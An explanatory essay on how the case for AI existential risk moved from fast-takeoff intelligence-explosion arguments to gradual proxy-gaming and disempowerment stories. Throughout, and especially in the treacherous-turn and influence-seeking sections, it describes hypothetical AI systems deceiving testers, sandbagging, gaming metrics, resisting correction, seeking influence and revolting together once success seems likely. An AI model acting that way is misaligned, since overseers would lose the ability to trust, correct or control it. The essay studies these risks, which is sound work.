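# From fast takeoff to gradual failure stories in the case for AI existential risk

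## What changed in the argument, and the terms needed to follow it

The case for AI existential risk is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or leave humanity alive with its prospects permanently ruined. In the early version, a single AI system would improve itself very quickly, overtake everyone else and take control. This account still has defenders, but since about 2018 proponents have added slower ones. In some, AI systems with the wrong goals gradually come to run much of the world. In others, people lose their influence over years or decades without any AI system taking power.

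In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described the change while it was under way. His main example of the older case was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He read it as combining a worry that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals with an assumption that one system's abilities would jump ahead of all others, and concluding that an existential catastrophe was likely. Some later writers kept the worry about goals but dropped the assumption of a jump. Others wrote about malicious users, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and found it hard to tell which of them actually motivated the people working on the problem.

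By 2024 there were many arguments for AI existential risk. Grace and Young (2024) set out ten of them in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, each with a few numbered premises and a few objections. They warn in a footnote that the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. One of the ten, that many experts take the risk seriously, does not describe a way for a catastrophe to happen. Counting routes is therefore more useful than counting arguments. A route is one causal path by which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe.

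### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This wording follows Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which lists extinction as one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. Most writers also apply the term to more than extinction. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who restricts it to extinction.

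Several of the slower accounts could end in a world where people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important. Whether that is a drastic loss depends partly on what one values. A reader who counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe will therefore see fewer routes to one, and probably a smaller total risk.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what humans want. Alignment in the first sense doesn't guarantee alignment in the second, because every AI system in a country might do what its owner asks while the economy those systems run serves the population less and less.

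Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom's book classified takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, partly because of the prospect of an intelligence explosion, the accelerating progress that results when AI systems improve AI. A takeoff might give one actor, human or machine, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

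### Fast progress without a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) measures a discontinuity by counting the years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, AI Impacts finds a jump in a record of chess programs' ratings in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. The method requires some judgement about how to extend the old trend.

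Speed is different from discontinuity. Suppose a score for what the best AI system can do doubles every six months. Starting from 1, it reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. This growth is very fast but has no discontinuity, because anyone who extended the first year's trend would have forecast the fifth year correctly. Now suppose the score in another field also starts at 1 but doubles only every two years, until a new system multiplies it by eight overnight. That jump is a large discontinuity, because it delivers three doublings, or six years of progress, at once. Yet after five years, this score has reached only about 45, even with the jump included.

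The size of a discontinuity depends on how fast the field was already progressing. In the faster field, the same eightfold leap would equal eighteen months of ordinary progress.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts a sudden switch to a faster mode of growth as a discontinuity, as well as a sudden jump in the level of progress. An intelligence explosion need not involve either. AI Impacts points out that each step in such a feedback loop may be only a little faster than the one before, which is not strictly a discontinuity, although people living through it might see little difference.

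The debate's vocabulary has obscured all this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, called his view "slow takeoff". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his definition as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At three per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedentedly fast. The blogger Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that readers hear "slow" and assume they have more time. They may have less, because if progress is smooth, AI systems start helping with AI research earlier, and very powerful AI may arrive sooner.

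*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still too steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and it involves no jump.

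### Three routes

On the sudden route, one or a few AI systems jump ahead in capability and take control. The rest of the world has too little time or power to respond.

On the proxy route, people train AI systems on measurable stand-ins for human goals, and the resulting misaligned systems come to run more and more of the world. Human control may then fade slowly or collapse in a crisis.

On the disempowerment route, institutions stop serving people because they no longer need them. No AI system seizes power, and each system may be doing what its owner wants.

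### From 2008 to 2025

The argument for a fast takeoff took shape in public in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected their posts, which gave the field the word "foom" for such rapid self-improvement. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the argument at book length in 2014.

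In February 2018 Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", which revived some of Hanson's arguments against a fast takeoff and added new ones. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, is the founding text of the proxy route. It says that AI catastrophe will probably not match the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators. Kulveit and colleagues added the disempowerment route in January 2025, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence even without an acute jump in AI capabilities.

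Later in 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and illustrates this with a story about one AI system. Some prominent people still believe in the sudden route, in some cases with more confidence than before, while others now worry mostly about other routes, so the newer theories have not replaced the older ones.

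People disagree about how deep the change goes. The philosopher William MacAskill said in a podcast interview that many of the most prominent people no longer push Bostrom's arguments. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* replies that the basic assumptions have survived and that only confidence in a jump has fallen. On this account, those who predict a jump and those who do not both expect extremely rapid progress once AI matches humans at everything relevant, but they differ over what the world will look like just before. This argument is persuasive about Christiano, who has said much the same. It fits the disempowerment route less well, because that route does not depend on rapid progress or on misaligned AI systems.

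### The logic of "or" and "and"

A case with several routes is a disjunction, an "or" claim, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. Let A be a catastrophe by the sudden route and B a catastrophe by the proxy route. Then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term keeps cases in which both happen from being counted twice. It can never exceed P(B), so "A or B" is at least as probable as A alone. If someone gives A 10 per cent and B 5 per cent, the probability of "A or B" is between 10 and 15 per cent, depending on how much the two overlap, and 14.5 per cent if they are independent.

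"A or B" is more probable than A alone, but it also rules out less. Proof that no AI system will ever jump ahead would refute A but not "A or B", which is false only if both A and B are false.

A conjunction is an "and" claim, true only if all its parts are true, so each added part can only lower its probability. Each route to catastrophe is a conjunction of steps. If a route has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole route has a chance of about 33 per cent. Christiano concedes the point in *What failure looks like*: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." In the first comment under the post, a reader called AI risk "disjunctive" enough that perhaps no single story could capture most of the probability, and listed five more scenarios. The vocabulary was already in use by then. The contents page of Hanson and Yudkowsky's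 debate lists a 2008 post by Yudkowsky titled "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc."

This arithmetic doesn't imply that people who add routes to their list have become more worried, because the rule compares two claims on the same evidence. Someone who gave the sudden route 20 per cent in 2014 might by 2019 have given it 5 per cent and the proxy route 8 per cent. Their list would have doubled, but their total would have dropped to at most 13 per cent.

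A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. For example, Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff, as he defines it, would be wrong if world output doubled within one year and no complete four-year doubling had come first. The claim that AI will at some time and in some way ruin humanity's prospects excludes nothing that anyone could observe by a given date, though it might still be true. Most claims about AI risk fall between these two and take the form of probabilities. No single observation refutes a probability outright, but an observation counts against a view if it was less likely under that view than under a rival one. Vold and Harris stress that existential catastrophes are unprecedented, so nobody can directly check claims about how or when they might occur. If one did occur, it would come too late to be a useful test. People can check only the earlier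 events that a given route to catastrophe would lead them to expect.

### Where people part

People disagree about whether the case for AI existential risk still needs a discontinuity, or sudden jump in AI capabilities. AI Impacts notes that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, and that without one, people might find and repair misaligned systems while they are still weak. Those who think the case survives without a discontinuity answer that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that a slightly misaligned system may be too useful to switch off.

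Christiano expects there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that seems to thrive by the usual measures while people lose control of it. If failure can look like prosperity for years, proponents of these routes need to name something we could observe that would be different if they were mistaken.

Christiano writes that if takeoff were fast enough, the basic problems would be essentially the same, but they would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. This suggests that the sudden and proxy routes share a cause, so good news about alignment would weaken the case for both. It would weaken the case for the disempowerment route much less, because Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment.

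## The original case: a sudden jump in capability

The argument for a sudden jump in capability began with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

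His premises don't establish that an explosion would occur, because a machine that can design a better machine might start a series of improvements that soon become negligible. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain stays below 20 points however many redesigns follow. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

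### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats a sudden jump in capability as a question about returns on investment. An AI system can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more mental work, which it can use in the same way. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive reinvestment and asks how large the returns are.

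His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000 before the team shut the reactor down. It grew this slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether a process sustains itself is therefore separate from how long each round takes.

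Yudkowsky sketches three ways this could go for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose that w units of mental work produce only log(w) units of improvement, because the easy gains run out quickly. A million units of work then produce about 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 to the original million produces roughly 0.00001 of a unit more. Someone might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the cost.

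In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI gradually speeds up that growth, and no single system matters very much.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. The first system to get sustained returns becomes much more capable before anyone could build a new chip factory, either by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing far more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a narrower version of this loop, in which the amount of hardware stays constant and only software improves.

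Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion starts from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so improving minds through natural selection does not seem to have had steeply diminishing returns. Humans then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the brain's basic algorithms. An AI system could do the equivalent of all three, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even the long version is indirect evidence, because engineers may struggle to make improvements that came easily through natural selection.

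### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same issue as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so it is high when a lot of work produces little improvement. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure the terms.

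At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to supply most of it. After that, every gain in ability adds to the effort available for the next gain. If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. The doublings come faster and faster only if recalcitrance falls.

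Suppose that an AI system does all the work of improving itself, and that its capability first doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on. However many there are, they all fit within

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If each doubling takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, the doubling times have no finite sum and there is no explosion. Capability keeps growing, but at a steadily falling percentage rate.

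| Length of each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the previous one | 38.9 months | just under 40 months |
| Same as the previous one | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 times the previous one | 15.9 years | 57.3 years |

In the top row, the second thousandfold gain takes about 33 days. In the bottom row it takes 41 years.

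Each doubling of capability doubles the work the system can do in a month. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.4/2, or 0.7, times as long. If it needs 2.2 times as much work, it takes 1.1 times as long. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the first case the next doubling still comes faster. An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, as long as each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before by some steady margin. To refute the argument, critics would have to show that research gets harder faster than the researchers get better, not just that it gets harder over time.

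Nothing physical can double infinitely often, so the model must fail before month 40. Bostrom says the same of his own example, in which outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the system contributes as much to its own improvement as outsiders do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the system matching the outsiders, its capability has grown a thousandfold. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling as the system improves, and he offers the numbers only as an illustration.

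Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times more computing power. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could finish the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Perhaps progress depends on one missing insight, and the system that finally incorporates it goes from below human level to far above it. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. AI might therefore seem stupid for decades and then cross the whole human range in a month.

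Readers of the guide *Superintelligence 6* found some of this unconvincing. One asked why a system that could read so well would not already have read most of the internet while learning to, and why its developers would have left cheap hardware unused. This was a good objection, since developers of language models later trained them on huge amounts of internet text well before the models could do everything people can.

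According to the guide, the most controversial step is instead the assumption that either progress will already be explosive before the crossover or the crossover is close. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, and its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. To reach the crossover, Google would need products that did most of its employees' work.

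These two objections apply to different claims. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates the sudden emergence of general AI from an "explosive aftermath", in which AI changes rapidly once it exists. He thinks people have tended to assume the two go together, and he considers sudden emergence less likely. Unused hardware and a missing insight are mainly reasons to expect sudden emergence, while an explosive aftermath is expected because of the feedback loop, which could start after a long and entirely gradual approach to human-level AI.

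### From a lead to control

Explosive growth matters for the sudden route because it can turn a small lead into a very large one. If two projects follow the 0.7 schedule and one is six months behind, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival when it completes its first doubling and about 36 times as capable when it completes its tenth. On the 1.1 schedule, the same six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable at the first doubling and only 1.15 times as capable at the tenth.

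Bostrom estimated how large a lead might be by looking at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The gap between the leader and the nearest rival ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. It was 49 months for the fission bomb. A takeoff lasting a few days would probably be over before the second project began its own.

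Even a takeoff that lasts a year could produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach what he calls strong superintelligence, which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A project that starts six months ahead of its rival reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover, which gives it time to disable the rival. Bostrom would count this as a decisive strategic advantage.

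Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that rivals might close the gap by imitating the leader. But he argues that a rival who falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, and that the leader could stop leaks or sabotage other projects. An AI system would also be unusually good at keeping secrets, because its parts need not have their own interests and no competitor could bribe them.

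A group with an overwhelming advantage may not use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom lists several reasons human organisations hold back: each additional resource benefits them less, they cannot foresee the results of a coup, conspirators fear that others will betray them, and world conquest would require appalling sacrifices. He argues that few of these would restrain a unified superintelligent agent that could see the consequences more clearly and win with smaller sacrifices. Such an agent could turn against the project that built it as well as the rest of the world.

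A sudden jump in capability might turn out well if the system had the same goals as its makers. Bostrom doubts that it would, because of the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, states this thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Many goals also give an agent reasons to survive, resist changes to its aims and acquire resources, whether or not anyone intended this.

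### The treacherous turn and the single try

Developers could test a new system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom objects that a sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals would also behave well, because being released would make it more likely to achieve those goals. It would act on them only when it was strong enough that human opposition would not matter. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such a system might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

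A test can distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one only if the two are likely to behave differently in it. Suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would be clever enough to pass every test, a perfect record leaves the chance at 50 per cent. If a misaligned system would have a one-in-five chance of failing each test, ten passes in a row lower the chance to about 10 per cent.

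An AI could become dangerous as it grows more capable even if it had not been plotting from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers, be charming and earn money. Later the AI becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier good behaviour was sincere, but that behaviour did not help anyone predict what it would do next.

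Bostrom expects experience with weaker AI to mislead people about the risks of smarter systems. In his scenario, driverless cars and military drones kill fewer people by mistake as their software improves over decades. The public, the industry and most scientists conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Bostrom warns that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

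Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again, and Bostrom observes that there can therefore be at most one. If developers also can't learn much about stronger systems by testing weaker ones, they have to solve alignment before they have seen the kind of system they need to align. The older argument therefore concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome.

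### Hanson's objection

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that growth is spread across many firms and innovations, so no single project is likely to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky later paraphrased this view, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the paraphrase was fair. In his paraphrase, no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the invention of human-level AI does not change that. For some time, the world economy would improve AI far more than any AI system could improve itself.

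Hanson also expected very fast growth. In work published in 1998, he predicted that machine intelligence would eventually make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether growth on this scale would be concentrated in one place. *Superintelligence 6* reports that Hanson asked why the argument for an explosion doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to create a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

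Yudkowsky replies that all past growth came from human brains that could not redesign themselves. People's tools improved, but the minds using them stayed much the same, so better tools did not lead to better minds that could improve the tools further. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own mind, which makes trends from an economy of human minds a poor guide to what it would do. *The Problem*, a later statement of the case for AI risk, also relies on this difference, pointing out that digital systems can be redesigned quickly even after deployment.

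This reply is better at explaining why growth might be fast than why it would be concentrated. If one firm's AI systems can improve themselves, so can those of its competitors. Yudkowsky asks whether "a global population of AIs trying to self-improve" could pass the critical point, which could lead to an explosion with no single winner. The sudden route therefore also requires rounds of improvement so short that the leader gains more in a few months than its rivals can copy, buy or steal in that time. Neither side had good measurements of this in 2008 or 2013. Yudkowsky's report ends by calling for people to state their assumed returns precisely enough to be tested against history.

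### What depends on the jump

In 2019 Adamczewski found that three steps in the argument of Bostrom's book depend on a sudden jump in capability: that a single AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. If these steps fail, the book no longer supports its conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

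AI Impacts' points about decisive advantage and early repair cover the first two steps. For the third, a reader's summary posted under Adamczewski's essay explains that a treacherous turn is harder to carry out without a jump, because weaker systems would presumably have tried to deceive people earlier and failed. Those weaker systems are the clumsy ones that give themselves away in one test out of five.

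The three steps depend on the jump to different degrees. In Bostrom's one-year example, growth is continuous but fast compared with the gap between the two projects, so a steep takeoff without a sudden leap might be enough for a decisive advantage. The treacherous turn depends more on whether developers catch the early deceivers, and on whether they then fix the cause or merely teach the next system to hide it better. Trial and error can fail without any jump. Another commenter described a scenario in which AI accidents worsen over years or even decades, with bitter political disagreement after each one. Some countries ban the research, others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help, and eventually one of the accidents is an existential catastrophe. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough to avoid this, but less confident the faster the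 takeoff.

The worry about misaligned goals also remains. In the argument that Adamczewski credits to Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace, human values will eventually lose prominence unless people solve alignment before advanced AI is widespread in the economy. According to the reader's summary, the older argument needed a large gap between the best AI system and the next best, while this one needs only a large gap between AI systems and people. That is a much easier condition to meet. But the conclusion is vaguer, and Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Grace took no position on whether the resulting harm would count as an existential risk.

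He also listed dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse and war. These do not depend crucially on a jump either, but he judged that they would rarely be existential in scale. The reader's summary adds that it was unclear why these dangers would be specific to AI rather than common to any important new technology.

Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were less detailed, which matters partly because he relied on the old argument's detail to criticise it. Bostrom had set out his steps in a whole book, so a critic could find the premise that several of them shared and ask what would happen without it. In 2019 the alternatives were scattered over a few blog posts. They might still have been correct, but critics had much less detail to examine.

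Adamczewski described people who prioritise AI because they think a discontinuity is probable, but one commenter thought he had left out a common attitude. The commenter's impression was that many people moved by the older arguments put the chance of a discontinuity below 50 per cent, and some considered it very unlikely, but they still thought it worth preparing for. The commenter did not know how large this group was. Related evidence comes from interviews that AI Impacts held with four researchers who were optimistic about AI safety, including Christiano and Rohin Shah, who summarised the interviews. All four considered discontinuities relatively unlikely, but some of them still worked on making AI safe.

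For someone with this attitude, the older argument never had to show that catastrophe was likely, but their priorities still depended on how likely a jump was. Suppose they gave a jump a 10 per cent chance and thought that half of all jumps would end in catastrophe. The sudden route would then carry a 5 per cent risk, easily enough to justify a career. If new evidence lowered the chance of a jump to 1 per cent, this risk would fall to 0.5 per cent, and they might reasonably decide to work on something else.

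## Gradual failure through measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano argued that AI would transform the world well before anyone built a vastly superhuman system. A worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first, and it would have nearly as large an effect. Christiano thought this version might raise economic growth to 50 per cent a year, and that extremely powerful AI would follow some years later. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

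He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles in a single year, which requires 100 per cent. AI Impacts searched history for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The possible cases fall between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

World output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. If AI makes half the goods in a $100 basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other prices alone, the basket costs $55. If AI makes the same goods ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50. Statistics based on this basket would barely differ between the two technologies.

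Christiano thought the best argument for a jump was that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or being useful, whereas developers will select for usefulness at every stage, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee will already be valuable. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution had still shown that a small change in design can produce a large gain in general ability. He also expected regulation and slow institutions to limit the effect of weaker AI, so that growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. If he is right about institutions, takeoff could be fast by Christiano's test even if the technology improved smoothly.

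### Getting what can be measured

If Christiano is right, AI will do much of the world's work before it can outthink everyone, and an alignment failure could spread through a whole economy. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes one way this could happen.

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked, so the helper has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

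Organisations already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because developers can use it to search enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score best. The results are good at first. Later, automated companies find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators is more profitable than serving people. Police forces make the public feel safer by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded.

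People notice many of these failures and correct them by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. But as the economy becomes more complicated, choosing the right corrections becomes too hard for unaided people, so they give that job to AI systems that also learn by trial and error to achieve something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but experts can reasonably disagree about whether it has, because people are in fact getting richer. Eventually human intentions have little effect on where society goes.

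Christiano would consider this a disaster even if nobody died, because he cares about people's influence over the long-term future as well as their wealth. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100 per cent of the future's value.

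### A small example

A measure can work well for years and then fail abruptly. Suppose an AI system has 10 units of effort to divide between serving users and inflating the metric its owner uses to judge it. Each unit of service adds 1 to the metric and gives users 1 unit of benefit. Each unit of inflating adds k to the metric and gives users nothing. The system maximizes the metric.

At k = 0.8, effort spent on service raises the metric more than the same effort spent on polishing, so the system spends all its effort on service. The metric is 10 and users get 10 units of benefit. As the system gets better at polishing, k rises to 0.9 and then 0.99, but the system's behaviour stays the same. When k passes 1, the system moves all its effort to polishing. At k = 1.2, the metric has risen to 12 and users get nothing. An owner who looks only at the metric will think the system has improved by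 20 per cent.

The loss is abrupt only if each unit of polishing is worth as much as the one before. If the return on polishing instead starts at k and falls by 0.1 with each unit of effort, the system polishes only until the return reaches 1, and users lose out more gradually.

| k | Users' benefit with constant returns to polishing | Users' benefit with falling returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
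| 1.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Audits can delay the loss. If auditors find and cancel half of all polishing, then with constant returns the system switches at k = 2 instead of k = 1. If k doubled every year, these audits would give users one more good year. Cancelling 90 per cent would give them a little over three more years. To protect users permanently, the auditors would have to improve as fast as the system does.

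In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine how general this problem is. The model describes the world as a list of features. True value can depend on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

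This can still leave the world better off than it was. In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best outcome has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if both started at 3 but a small gain if both started at 2. Neth argues that maximising a proxy eventually does harm if the world already has enough of some unmeasured feature that losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. That condition seems likely to hold for something like people's control over their own future, although the result does not establish how soon the harm would come.

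### Systems that seek influence

In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue the measures people give them. In Part II, some of them seek influence, which for Christiano includes control of the military.

Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought long-term influence and understood its situation would also try to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems with high scores. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a good record would not show that the system was safe.

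Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals give a system reasons to seek influence, while few match what its developers intend. However, developers improve systems in small steps, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending to have them. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

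If training produced AI systems that seek influence, this behavior would be hard to remove. People who give more power to systems that seem honest reward them for seeming honest, whether or not they are. To catch a system that is only pretending, overseers need to understand something that it does not. Once AI systems can outthink people, the overseers will have to be AI systems too, and training may have made them seek influence as well.

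For a long time, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company disappears with the money. People may fix these small failures so well that no medium-sized disaster persuades them to take more expensive precautions. Eventually they depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail, which disrupts others, and frightened people make things worse. Afterwards, people cannot get rid of the powerful influence-seeking systems that remain. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

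Many systems may fail together because they share a weakness. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents all make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. If three independent checkers each miss one fault in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand, but three copies with identical blind spots will still miss one in ten.

Influence-seeking systems may also act together because they face the same incentives. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 10 to such a system, a successful revolt is worth 40 and a failed revolt is worth nothing. The system will revolt once its chance of success exceeds 25 per cent. A crisis that raises the chance from 20 to 30 per cent will lead every system in this position to revolt, even though none has become more capable.

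The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this part of the story. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, he pointed out, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many Chinese military commanders did become warlords around the same time without strong coordination, and that today's leaders mostly hold back because they would gain little. Ngo thought a joint revolt would be difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When he reread the story later, he found it too vague about which institutions AI systems would have to control, and he became less confident in it. His criticism is fair, because Christiano explains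 why systems might try to revolt much better than he explains how enough of them would succeed.

### A gradual story with a sudden end

Part II of *What failure looks like* ends in a sudden collapse, so the stories can't be sorted neatly into "gradual" and "sudden". One reviewer called Part II the classic treacherous turn, carried out "piecemeal across Society" by many systems instead of one. Christiano agreed that it was closer to *Terminator* than a report in Vox had suggested.

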